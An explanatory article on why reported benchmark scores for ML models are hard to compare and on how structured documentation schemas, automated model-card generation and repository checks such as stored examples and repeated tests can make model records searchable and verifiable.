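For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That makes errors hard to detect, but it doesn't by itself prevent comparison, since a single leaderboard may test hundreds of models under the same conditions. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the threshold. GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

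Some of these conflicts may come from matching models by name. Reuel and colleagues report MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2" of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organizations may not have tested the same one.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may include the test questions, which is known as contamination. Suppose both models in the worked example would get 80% of unfamiliar questions right, but the first has memorized the answers to 100 of the 1,000. It would have got about 80 of those right anyway, so it gains about 20 correct answers and scores about 82%. The conditions match and the paired test could well find a significant difference, yet the first model is no better at answering new questions.

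Readers can tell whether test questions leaked into the training data only from information about that data, such as its latest date or the result of a search for the questions. If the search identifies the leaked questions and the testers have published results for each question, anyone can remove the leaked ones and recalculate both scores. Evaluation Cards does not yet have a structured field for contamination. It can appear in the free text on a benchmark's limitations, but that text does not affect the completeness score, and Reuel and colleagues call a structured field the most important near-term addition.

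Test developers can reduce the risk by keeping the questions secret. They can still publish each model's result on each question, identified only by number, so that readers can make paired comparisons without seeing the test. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sound.

### Selective reporting

Developers who test their own models can choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 20 independent tests, and on each test the first has a 2.5% chance of a significant win by luck. The chance that it wins at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Its developer could then publish only a winning result, with every condition correctly recorded, and readers couldn't tell that the other 19 tests had been run.

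Developers can make the same choice within a single test. A developer who tried Verma's five orders of solved examples could report 69.8% and leave out the run that scored 35.8%. The record needs to state how many set-ups the developer tried as well as the order used, because the order alone would help others repeat the result but would not reveal that the developer had chosen the best of five.

Independent testing limits selective reporting, but it is uneven. In the data behind Evaluation Cards, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The data include only published results, not tests that developers ran and kept private, so they cannot show how common selective reporting is.

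### From a benchmark to a particular use

Even a fair benchmark comparison may poorly predict which model will do a particular job better. Berriche and colleagues found that one underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 security tasks. A model strong on one task therefore tends to be strong on most, so benchmarks are useful for excluding weak models.

Benchmark scores are less reliable for choosing between good models. In two pairs of tasks with similar content, the model rankings agreed only weakly (0.29 and 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Much of the disagreement came from scoring rules, such as whether a partly right answer earned any credit. Four of the eight benchmarks also consisted almost entirely of knowledge questions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model would analyse a new attack.

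The user's own software can also change the result. In Pape and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% on GSM8K with the reference engine but 74.3% with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Someone who saw the first score on a model card and then used Ollama would get less accurate results than the card led them to expect.

Users can avoid most of these problems by testing the shortlisted models on their own examples, with the software they plan to use. The test can be small if they record each model's result on each example. Suppose a company tries two models on 200 customer emails, and only the first is right on 12 of them and only the second is right on three. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3.5% of the time.

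## How a documentation schema works

A large repository may offer thousands of models for the same task, but a user can test only two or three on their own examples. Software can help the user choose which ones to test if it can read the facts about each model, but it cannot do this reliably when developers state those facts in ordinary sentences. With a schema, developers fill in defined fields, software checks the entries, and users search them.

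### From two cards to two records

Imagine two models that recognise diseases in photographs of tomato plants. Their developers wrote these cards:

> **LeafNet** identifies which of ten diseases a tomato leaf has. We fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the TomatoLeaf photographs, and it classifies 94% of the test images correctly. The model is 98 MB and has an Apache licence.

> **CropDoc** detects tomato diseases from phone photos. We trained it from scratch on our customers' photos, which we can't share. Its accuracy is 0.91 on photos from 12 farms. It is about 45 MB and has an MIT licence.

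A person can see that the two models do the same job, but a program that searches for the word "leaf" finds only the first, and a program that looks for a percentage finds no score for the second.

The repository's designers choose the facts that users want to search or compare, and define a field for each:

| Field | Type | Permitted values | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `task` | Term | One entry from the repository's list of tasks | Yes |
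| `licence` | Term | One entry from a list of licences | Yes |
| `size_mb` | Number | Megabytes, above 0 | Yes |
| `base_model` | Identifier | A listed model, with its version | Yes |
| `training_data` | List of identifiers | Listed datasets, with their versions | Yes |
| `accuracy_percent` | Number | Top-1 accuracy, from 0 to 100 | No |
| `test_data` | Identifier | A listed dataset, with its version and split | Only with an accuracy |

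A field's type determines what software can do with its entries. If sizes were stored as text, a program would sort a 450 MB model before a 98 MB one, because it would compare the first characters. The field's name includes the unit, so developers are less likely to mix gigabytes and megabytes.

Each extra required field makes the records more complete but excludes packages whose developers don't have the information. The designers leave accuracy optional because some developers have not tested their models, but they require any record that reports accuracy to name the test data.

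Filling in the fields makes developers more precise. LeafNet's card lists only "ResNet-50", but its record has to include the specific version of that model. The schema also loses some information. CropDoc's card includes a reference to phone pictures, which matters to a farmer with a phone, but the schema has no field for it. The repository should therefore keep the free text next to the record.

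### Names and identifiers

LeafNet's developer could call the model's task "image classification", "plant pathology" or "leaf diagnosis". A controlled vocabulary permits only one of these, so a single search finds every model for the task.

Every Eval Ever, the shared schema and collection for test results, allowed one model to be recorded under two names. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. A search for either spelling misses about half of the model's results.

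Tasks and licences change slowly enough that a schema can use a fixed list of each. New datasets and models appear every day, so a repository gives each one an identifier when somebody registers it. Hugging Face identifies a dataset by its repository name, such as `stanfordnlp/imdb`, which does not show the version. A dataset can have an identifier even if its owner keeps the files private, so CropDoc's developer can register the farm photographs as `cropdoc-farms@1`.

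Somebody has to keep a fixed list of allowed values up to date. ClawBench, a test for AI agents that use a web browser, has a file meant to register it as a benchmark on Hugging Face. The file correctly identified `clawbench-eval` as the software that runs the test, but it failed validation because that name was not on Hugging Face's list. According to a comment in the file, Hugging Face has to add the name before the file can pass.

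An entry called `other` avoids such delays. Hugging Face allows it for licences and asks developers to add the licence's name and a link. But a search for `other` returns every model with a custom licence, whatever that licence permits.

### Blank fields

A schema can replace ambiguous blanks with special entries such as `unknown`, `withheld` and `not_applicable`, and can limit which fields accept them. A blank then means only that nobody filled in the field. CropDoc's developer trained it from scratch, so `not_applicable` is a valid entry for its base model. It would not be valid for training data, because every trained model has training data.

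Search programs have to take these entries into account. Suppose a user wants to test models on the TomatoLeaf photographs and needs ones that were not trained on them. A simple program looks for records whose training data does not include `tomatoleaf`. It correctly leaves out LeafNet, but it returns CropDoc because that record lists `withheld` instead. The record does not show that CropDoc's developer avoided those photographs, so a better program would list CropDoc separately, as a model whose training data is undisclosed.

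A schema also has to define what special entries such as "unknown" mean. In Every Eval Ever, 80.6% of results do not state which service ran the model, and another 18.4% list it as "unknown". A person may have entered "unknown" after looking for the answer, or conversion software may have filled it in automatically, so readers cannot learn much from the difference between "unknown" and a missing entry.

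Model-hosting sites sometimes fill blank metadata fields with a guess. If a developer had not named a library, Hugging Face used to assume that a model with a certain configuration file worked with the company's own Transformers library. It stopped doing this for repositories created after August 2024. Software that reads the metadata directly must therefore check when a repository was created to interpret a blank field as the site does.

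### Validation and search

The developers now submit their records. CropDoc's needs two attempts:

| Field | LeafNet | CropDoc, first attempt | CropDoc, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `task` | image-classification | tomato disease detection | image-classification |
| `licence` | apache-2.0 | mit | mit |
| `size_mb` | 98 | about 45 | 45 |
| `base_model` | resnet50@2 | not_applicable | not_applicable |
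| `training_data` | tomatoleaf@1 | withheld | withheld |
| `accuracy_percent` | 94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| `test_data` | tomatoleaf@1/test | cropdoc-farms@1/test | cropdoc-farms@1/test |

The validation software accepts LeafNet's record. It rejects CropDoc's first attempt because the task is not on the list and "about 45" is not a number. The developer corrects both entries, and the second attempt passes.

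A user then searches for a small, accurate model with a permissive licence:

```
task = image-classification
licence = apache-2.0 or mit
size_mb ≤ 100
accuracy_percent ≥ 90
```

The search finds LeafNet and misses CropDoc. CropDoc is right 91% of the time, but its developer entered 0.91 in a field that expects a percentage, so the database lists its accuracy as 0.91%. The software accepted the entry because 0.91 lies between 0 and 100. The designers could add a warning for scores below 1, but banning them would be too strict, since a very bad model might really score that low.

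After the developer changes the entry to 91, the search finds both models. It also finds small classifiers of cats and cars, because the schema has no field for what is in the pictures. The user still does not know which model is better, because the scores of 94 and 91 come from different tests, as the last row shows.

Designers also have to decide what happens to fields that are not in the schema. Batzner and colleagues closed the top level of theirs, so software rejects any unrecognised field there. This catches misspelt names. If LeafNet's developer typed `accuracy_percentage`, an open schema would accept the record, and searches by accuracy would silently miss the model. A closed schema needs another place for unexpected facts, and Every Eval Ever has an `additional_details` field for them. Each record also states which version of the schema it follows, so the designers can add fields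 later without rewriting old records.

### Hugging Face's two formats

Hugging Face's metadata block describes a model's lineage well. A developer can name the base model and state whether the new one is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. If the developer gives only the base model, the site infers the relationship. Users can then list every quantized version of a particular model.

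However, the block guarantees very little because its fields are optional. Its original format for test results also put facts in the wrong fields. One documented example gives the language model Yi-34B a score of 64.59 and lists the metric as "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)". That is the name of the test and the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the actual metric is missing. A program could find all tests with 25 examples only if its programmer knew that this number might be in brackets at the end of a name.

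According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), the site introduced leaderboards and a new format for submitting results in February 2026. The format, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* page describes as a work in progress, requires the benchmark, the task within it, and the score. The benchmark version, date and source are optional. Details of the set-up, such as "no-tools", go in an optional free-text note.

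A benchmark's maintainers can record some of the missing conditions once for everyone, in a file that may name the test software and the split. If they use Inspect, an open-source test program, the file must also specify how to prompt the model and score its answers. The example for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, includes the full instructions to the model and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. This is efficient because hundreds of results can refer to one description. But people can also submit scores they obtained in some other way, and readers may be able to learn this only from the note.

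The format has no field for the unit either. Hugging Face's own examples include a score of 20.90 on Humanity's Last Exam, evidently a percentage, and one of 0.412 on the science test GPQA, evidently a fraction. If two developers used different units on the same leaderboard, a model that scored 41.2% could rank below one that scored 20.9%, much as CropDoc disappeared from the search.

A format description written for people can be ambiguous. The same page calls one field in the benchmark file `scores`, but its example uses `scorers`. Developers need a machine-readable schema or a validator to find out which is right.

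### Schemas with more detail

Google's Model Card Toolkit creates a model card from a structured record. One record can produce a web page or a plain-text document, so developers can change the layout without editing the facts. TensorFlow's *Model Card* page states that the toolkit strictly enforces its schema, but that version 2.0 will lift this restriction. The schema has a field for charts, which the toolkit stores as images. An ordinary search cannot find error rates that appear only in a chart, so a record may contain a result without making it available for comparison.

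The repository described in *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these designs to what Xiu and colleagues proposed. It holds 30 published medical imaging models, each with a metadata file in the same format. When someone submits a model, software checks the file against a schema that defines which fields are required or optional and the type of each value. The fields cover most of the original model card and add facts that matter for scans, such as the recommended maximum thickness of each image slice and whether the training images came from patients who had received a contrast agent.

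Users can search for models that take a CT scan and outline the upper left lobe of the lung, then view their details side by side. Nürnberg and colleagues still consider it difficult to compare models by their reported scores alone, because developers test them on different numbers and kinds of patients. They therefore package every model so that it runs with the same command. They ran three lung models on 422 scans and compared the results with expert outlines, which existed for 303 patients. All three did well, though one scored about 0.01 lower on the left lung, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert outline.

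The metadata helps users find suitable models, and the common packaging makes them easy to test. The collection shows that a strict schema can work, but it is weak evidence of how one would work on a site with three million models. Its models all come from peer-reviewed publications in a single field, and Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements create extra work for contributors.

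Other designers have focused on the questions users might ask. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (Li, Hai and colleagues, 2022) lists seven searches that repositories at the time could not support. One is for models trained on ImageNet with an accuracy above 90%, which requires little more than a training-data field and a well-defined score. Another is for models suited to small devices, which requires a record of speed and memory use on named hardware. A third is for a model that detects people "with no gender bias". No schema can support that search until somebody decides which test measures bias and how small a difference counts as no bias.

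Li and colleagues divide the information into four groups: the model's configuration, its datasets, its individual predictions, and its performance on particular hardware. A later paper, *Metadata Representations for Queryable Repositories of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kant and colleagues, 2023), presents Macaroni, a tool that searches several repositories at once. Such a tool can find only the information that the repositories provide, and PyTorch Hub, for example, provided only README files.

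*MRM3* (Čop, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) presents a working documentation schema for 22 models that estimate a device's position from radio signals. The schema specifies the unit for each measurement, and a program checks the records before they enter a graph database. The database stores each model, dataset and device once and links them, so a search can find every model trained on a given dataset.

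The example search ranks models by the energy they use per prediction. The top-ranked model used 0.072 joules, and a different kind of model for the same dataset used 0.326. This comparison is reasonable because both models ran on the same device. But the search does not account for accuracy, and the five most efficient models come from four datasets, so a user could end up with a model that uses little energy but predicts poorly.

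Čop and colleagues also left out the licence, which they did not consider crucial for automated selection. A company that chose models automatically from the database could then install one it has no right to use.

### Component inventories

Companies also keep inventories of the software in their products, partly to find which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for these inventories, and Erfan and colleagues note that both have begun to include information about AI. In CycloneDX, a model is a component like any other, with a name, version, licence and links. Another part of the record holds model-card information such as datasets, hyperparameters, limitations and ethical considerations.

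Erfan and colleagues based their survey on CycloneDX records, which they created with a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool also scores each record's completeness out of 100. Required fields, general metadata and basic information about the component count for 20 points each, model-card information for 30 and external links for 10.

Every record had all of its required fields, but on average only 19.5% of the model-card information. The required fields include the format version and the record's serial number, which the tool can supply for any model. They describe the record and contain almost no information about the model. The average completeness score was 54, and no record scored below 46, so even records with very little information about the model appeared almost half complete.

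Inventories are therefore useful for tracking models a company already has, but not yet for choosing new ones. The table compares them with the other designs.

| Design | What a record must have | What it describes well | Main gap for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, model metadata | Nothing | Task, licence, base model | Training settings stay in free text |
| Hugging Face, test results | Benchmark, task, score | Source of the score | Set-up is an optional note |
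| Model Card Toolkit | Only fields from the schema, before version 2.0 | The contents of a full card | Charts are images |
| MHub.ai | Valid metadata, sample data, a passed test run | Type of scan, inputs and outputs | Covers only medical imaging |
| MRM3 | The structure in the schema | Energy use, speed, hardware | No licence |
| Li and colleagues' design | No set minimum | Performance on given hardware | Repositories lack much of the information |
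| CycloneDX, as OWASP's tool writes it | Mostly facts about the record | Identity, licence, links | Model-card part is mostly empty |

### Moving records between repositories

Two repositories with different schemas can exchange records if someone writes a mapping, which lists the matching fields and gives a rule for converting each one. For example, EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that copies each test result's benchmark, task, score and date into Hugging Face's format and adds a link to the original record. The converter currently works for four benchmarks.

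The Hugging Face copy leaves out most of the evaluation conditions because Hugging Face has no separate fields for the temperature, the other generation settings or the version of the test software. People can follow the link to read these in the original record, but they can't search for them using Hugging Face's fields.

The converter also looks for results already on the model's page. If it finds a different score for the same benchmark and task, it reports a conflict for a person to review. This is a sensible precaution, but both scores can be valid, as with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores.

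Categories can also differ in detail. Some of the lung models on MHub.ai outline each lobe separately, while another outlines each whole lung. Nürnberg and colleagues could combine the lobes into lungs to compare them, but they could not have divided the lungs into lobes. Documentation can lose detail in the same way. If a repository that records the edition of ImageNet sends its records to one that lists only "ImageNet", the edition will be missing from any records sent back.

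The most dangerous differences are between fields that share a name. Perplexity per word and perplexity per token would both fit into a field called `perplexity`, and a converter that matched fields by name would copy the numbers without an error message. Even one organisation can define a field two ways. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, which documents an older version of the company's Python library, defines `language` as the language of the model's training data or metadata, while a release guide in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* tells developers to list the languages the model supports. A model trained on English and some German might work well only in English, so the two definitions could lead to different entries.

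Converters sometimes have to guess. Batzner and colleagues' converter for HELM, a widely used test program, looks up which service ran the model. If the lookup fails, it infers the service from other information. Such guesses save a lot of work, but they should be marked as guesses in the new record, or readers will take them for facts that the tester reported.

### A small core or one large schema

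Mamirov and colleagues argue against creating another comprehensive standard, such as a single schema for every kind of model, because developers already face several and may not adopt it. They also doubt that governments could soon agree on a worldwide rule, or that general advice to write better model cards would make them consistent.

One proposal is that every "high-impact" model should have a core of 20 to 30 documentation fields, on top of existing model cards. These fields would include the model's intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would publish the core as a machine-readable file and could extend it.

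It is hard to agree on what belongs in the core. Mamirov and colleagues have implemented their idea as a scorecard. Its published table has 36 items, although they count 23 in the paper. Fourteen of the 36 concern critical risks or safety tests, and these carry 45% of the points. They include cyber risk, deception, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). These items make sense for a powerful chatbot, but most would be `not_applicable` for LeafNet. The scorecard has no separate item for the licence or for ordinary test scores, which people choosing a model often need first.

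Čop and colleagues likewise chose fields for automated selection, and Nürnberg and colleagues chose theirs for hospitals and researchers. Each list suits its purpose, but none would be a good core for all ML packages. A general core should contain only what nearly every package has: an identifier and version, the task, the inputs and outputs, the licence, the size, the base model, the training data, and any test results with their conditions. Specialists could add extensions for their own fields. An extension for medical imaging would include the type of scan, and one for language models would include safety tests. One for agriculture would include the crop, so that a search for tomato models would no longer return models for cats and cars.

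The advantage of a single large schema is that each term has one definition. Separate groups might use the same name for different things. For example, "modality" means CT or MRI to a radiologist, but text, images or sound to a chatbot developer. A repository can reduce this problem by keeping a public list of extension fields and requiring prefixed names, such as `medical.modality`. Free tags, which Hugging Face allows, are easier to add but have no definitions, so one developer may write `finance` and another `banking`.

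On balance, a core with extensions is the better choice. A universal schema would take years to negotiate, and few people need to compare a tomato classifier with a lung model on anything beyond the core. A repository could also move popular extension fields into the core over time. It could use tests similar to those of Batzner and colleagues, who admitted a field to their schema only if an existing source reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it.

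### Errors that pass validation

Validation checks a record against the schema, not against the model. If LeafNet's developer had entered 94 for a model that scores 84, or left out one of its training datasets, the record would still have passed. Finding such errors requires other evidence, such as the model's files or a new test.

Software can also accept an entry with no useful content. Nearly all of the CycloneDX records had a model description, but Erfan and colleagues found that few of these contained more than placeholder text. A minimum length would not help much, because a developer could meet it by pasting in a long paragraph about the company.

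Two accurate records may match on every field and still describe different tests. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. For one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings refer to the same item, they used the same recipe as the official run but got different questions because the data-processing software had changed how it ordered the rows. On another benchmark, the official replies from a model called Pythia were all blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced text and scored slightly higher. Since zero is a valid score, the researchers found the problem only because the individual replies were available.

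## Filling in the fields and checking them

Validation covers only a record's form, so users also need to know where each value came from and whether anyone has checked it. A value can enter a record in four ways: the developer writes it, the training program saves it, a language model extracts it from papers and files, or the repository measures it.

Only the developer can explain the intentions and reasons behind a model, such as what LeafNet is for. But developers forget, exaggerate and mistype, as CropDoc's developer did with the figure of 0.91.

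A training program can record facts about a model while they are still exact. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) describes research collections of neural networks in which every model comes with a machine-readable file of its hyperparameters, and the collections also include the training protocol, the dataset and a checkpoint for every epoch. But a program can log only what it processes. If LeafNet's developer deleted blurred photographs by hand before training, the deletion would not appear in the log.

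A repository can count a model's weights and run the model to measure its speed or accuracy. The *Model Evaluation Platform*, an early version of a site run by the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, applies microscopy models from the BioImage Model Zoo repository to several public datasets. Users can view the predictions and filter for models with benchmark scores. Scores from a single tester are more likely to be produced under the same conditions than scores from many developers, but the tester needs computing time and labelled images.

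None of this helps much with the millions of existing packages, whose developers may no longer work on them. For those, the easiest option is to have a language model read whatever documents there are.

### Rearranging existing cards

In August 2026, Toma and colleagues published tests of two such tools. MCTidy moves the contents of an existing card into a common template, and MCGenie writes a new card from a model's other files. The template has the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, plus the two on use and hardware drawn from the study of user questions.

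MCTidy gives a card and the template to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and prompts it to put the existing information into the right sections without changing or adding anything. If the card has nothing on a subject, the model should write "Not available." Anything that doesn't fit elsewhere goes into a final section called "Additional Information".

Rearranging a card splits up its sentences, which makes it hard to see whether any information was lost. So the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o mini, break each of 48 original cards into a checklist of single facts. For example, a sentence about the image generator Stable Diffusion became three items: what type of model it is, that it can produce photo-realistic images, and that it accepts any text. Two researchers corrected the checklists over three rounds, and one of them then looked for every item in the rearranged cards.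 The median checklist had 69 items.

In the median card, 93.8% of the items were kept in full and 4.5% were missing altogether. Six cards lost nothing, while the worst kept 47.9%. Some of the lost items were trivial, such as a line asking readers to cite the paper, but others would matter to users, such as a tip that adding commas makes a speech model pause.

Only 28 of 1,440 sections and subsections (1.9%) held misplaced content. Three language models judged each section, and the researchers reviewed only those that a majority had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. MCTidy could also avoid misplacing content by moving it to "Additional Information", which made up 9.8% of the median card and often held images that belonged elsewhere.

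The additions are a bigger problem for comparison. Despite the instructions, 147 sections (10.2%) contained invented or misread content. The sections on intended users and on ethics had the most errors, each in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy often listed "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original card named only some of these groups or none. In ten ethics sections it copied the template's description of what to write, and for one DeepSeek model it added broad claims about safety practices.

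Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to spot. That is fair if the developer checks the draft against the original. But if a repository published the drafts unchecked, a search by intended user would return nearly every model.

### Writing cards from a model's files

For MCGenie, the researchers removed the 48 original cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, except the weights and other large files. These were mostly configuration files, code, and tokenizer files, which define how the model splits text. For 26 models, they also provided a paper. They instructed Gemini in the prompt to use only these sources, cite one for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the sources didn't contain enough.

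Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the others had one to three incorrect sections each. A section counted as correct if language models found support for its text in the files it cited, so a false statement that MCGenie had copied faithfully from a paper would also have counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each section, and GPT-5 decided the cases where their verdicts differed. One of these judges was the model that had written the cards, and the researchers did not verify the verdicts by hand.

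About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were guesses. In one card, MCGenie inferred a model's language from its name. The rest were faulty citations, some caused by conflicting sources. For example, the configuration file for the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of 250,880 entries, while the paper gives 250,680.

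Disagreement between sources also caused an error in the card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model. MCGenie wrote that the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels, the number given in the paper, but the configuration file specifies 128. The paper presumably describes an earlier version. A tool could avoid this kind of mistake by giving priority to the configuration file for technical settings, since the software loads that file.

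The table gives the number of cards, out of 48, in which a section was empty.

| Section | Original card, rearranged | Card written by MCGenie |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Training data preprocessing | 20 | 7 |
| Test datasets | 11 | 17 |
| Test data preprocessing | 36 | 20 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Memory needed to load the model | 30 | 18 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

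The first column shows how much is missing even from long cards for popular models. Three quarters of them did not explain how the developers prepared the test data, which a reader needs to know to compare scores. MCGenie filled some of these gaps from other files but introduced new ones. It probably missed licences because Hugging Face keeps them at the top of the card, and the researchers had removed that part.

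A filled section may also cover less than its heading suggests. Only four of 26 cards had nothing on training data preprocessing when the researchers withheld the paper, but 12 of 34 had nothing on it when they withheld the tokenizer file. MCGenie evidently often described how the model splits text, which leaves out how the developers filtered the training data.

### The choice of cards

Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models to find the 48 cards. Only 231 had an English card with at least 1,000 words, excluding code blocks. The researchers then dropped derivative models, kept one card per organization, and removed 13 unsuitable cards by hand. Long cards are a demanding test of whether MCTidy loses information, and MCGenie's cards can be compared with them.

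But Laufer and colleagues found that the median card on Hugging Face has about 238 words, so the tests leave out the cards that most need help. With a short card, MCTidy has less information to lose but more empty sections to pad, so the effect is less clear. MCGenie will probably do worse on little-known models because they are less likely to have a paper, and 23 of the 26 cards it generated without the paper named no test dataset.

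Tools are also untested on derivative models. These models' files often come largely from the parent model, so a tool could easily present the parent's training as the derivative's. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes reading the files, but they would have the same shortage of sources.

### MetaGAI and earlier studies

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested automatic card writing on a much larger scale. They collected 2,541 papers, each with the GitHub and Hugging Face pages for the same model or dataset. Language models wrote the reference cards from all three sources. One picked out relevant passages, three wrote drafts, and an editor model checked and merged them. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone.

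| Language model | Quality of its model cards (1–5) | Share of the reference cards' fields that it filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% |

So a card can be well written and still omit most of the facts. Qwen did best on both measures, but it may have had an advantage because it had also picked out the passages for the reference cards. The reference cards are also imperfect. Two doctoral students rated 100 of them, giving average scores that ranged from 3.67 to 4.48 out of 5, and agreed with each other only moderately.

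Giving Qwen all three sources for 100 cards barely changed its ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen left fields empty because it is poor at finding facts scattered through long documents, not because the paper lacked them. The evidence is weak, since completeness was not among the five qualities they rated.

These results can't show whether MCGenie is better or worse than the models in *MetaGAI*. Toma and colleagues counted the cards that had no errors and used human-written cards for comparison, while Zhang and colleagues averaged ratings and used references written by language models.

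*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already found that generated cards were more complete than human ones. Its tool, CardGen, answers 31 questions about a model by searching the model's paper and GitHub description. For a sample of 50 models, human raters compared cards generated by seven language models with cards written by Hugging Face staff. The scores for each quality add up to 36, so they are evidently average ranks, with 8 for the best of the eight cards. Claude 3 Opus's cards averaged 7.28 for completeness and 6.56 for accuracy, while the human cards averaged 1.92 and 6.66. GPT-3.5's cards averaged 4.51 for accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that if a paper overstates how good its model is, the generated card may do the same.

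### Facts that nobody recorded

Suppose LeafNet's developer deleted the blurred photographs and never mentioned it. The deletion affected the model's 25 million weights, but nobody can work out from them which photographs were missing. The deletion is not in any paper or log either, so a better language model would not find it.

A repository can still measure LeafNet's size, speed and accuracy years later, because these are properties of the model itself. Facts about the model's history, such as who labelled the photographs or how many training runs the developer discarded, cannot be measured later, so someone has to record them at the time. If nobody did, and the developer cannot remember, the correct entry is `unknown`.

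Language models tend to fill in fields with reassuring text. Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Model Insights*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 how various language models were trained, and it often answered "3 V100 GPUs" regardless of the model. In *MetaGAI*, the drafts by three models were unusually similar in the ethics section, mostly because the sources contained little on the subject and the models wrote much the same filler.

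A reader who sees a blank field knows to ask the developer, but one who reads "the data underwent standard cleaning" may think the question is settled. A survey that counts filled sections would record that sentence as an improvement over a blank. Automatic similarity measures don't catch the problem either. Singh and colleagues found that an answer naming the wrong test dataset still scored 0.795 for similarity to the right one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

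MCGenie's prompt handles this sensibly by allowing "Insufficient information" as an answer and requiring citations. A schema could also store the origin of each value, such as `author`, `training_log`, `extracted` or `measured`, and require a link to the source passage for anything extracted. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check, and the links would make checking much faster by taking people straight to the passage.

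### Four checks on a finished record

A repository can check a record by running the model on a stored example, repeating a reported test, verifying a signature, or comparing versions. The table shows which false statements about LeafNet each check would catch.

| What is false | Stored example | Repeated test | Signature | Version comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions for scaling the photographs | Yes | Usually | No | No |
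| The accuracy, given as 94% instead of 84% | No | Yes | No | No |
| The source of the weights, which an intruder has replaced | If the output changes | If the score changes | Yes | If it covers the weights file |
| The version to which the score belongs | No | If the score has changed | If it covers both score and weights | Yes |
| The training data, with one dataset left out | No | No | No | No |

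No check catches the last error, so users have to trust the developer about training data unless someone else kept a record.

### Stored examples

*BioImage Model Zoo* (Ouyang, Beuttenmueller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the repository tests models. Each contributor must supply a test image and the output the model should produce from it. The Zoo's software runs the model on the image and compares the result with the supplied output, and a human curator then accepts or rejects the model. Established partner groups can contribute without the curator's approval.

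Contributors can run the checks themselves before they submit a model. The Galaxy Project's training course *Contribute to the BioImage.IO models* describes one command that validates the record's format and another that tests the running model. The Zoo's *Get started* guide shows a passing report for a model nicknamed affable-shark. Every output value matched the expected value within a small tolerance, in two file formats. The software also ran the model on images of several sizes and on different numbers of images at once.

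The second check finds problems that the first cannot. A *Core Compatibility Report* on the model zealous-snail marks the format as valid, but 7,494 of the model's 3,932,160 output values differed from the expected values by more than the tolerance. In one of the largest differences, the model returned 0.632 instead of 0.642. The *Core Compatibility Report* on modest-cow lists 319 mismatches among 131,072 values, and the one on educated-water-buffalo lists 87 among the same number.

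Fewer than one value in 400 was off in each case, and the cause may be harmless, such as different hardware. If a user's program counts every value above 0.5 as part of a cell, an error of 0.01 matters only for values close to 0.5. A wrong scaling instruction would usually change far more of the output.

The test shows that the package runs as it did for its developer, but not that the output is right, because the developer normally creates the expected output by running the model. If LeafNet misclassifies blight as rust, the expected output will contain the same error and the package will pass. Ouyang and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee how a network will perform on new data, and they rely on contributors to recommend ways to validate each model.

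Nürnberg and colleagues use the same method for the medical models on MHub.ai and add an independent reproducibility check of each submission. They keep the example and its reference output in a public archive, and every model comes with a comparison tool, so a hospital can repeat the test on its own machines. Chatbots are harder to test this way because one different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

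### Repeated tests

Detecting a false score requires running the test again. With the same weights, images and settings, the result should match almost exactly. If the reported accuracy was 94% and the new run gave 84%, that would mean the developer made an error or some condition differed. If the tester uses new photographs, a small gap could also be sampling error.

A failed rerun shows only that two results disagree. The test software may have caused the disagreement, as it did when rows were reordered in one of Batzner and colleagues' reruns, so the repository should ask the developer for an explanation before labeling a score false.

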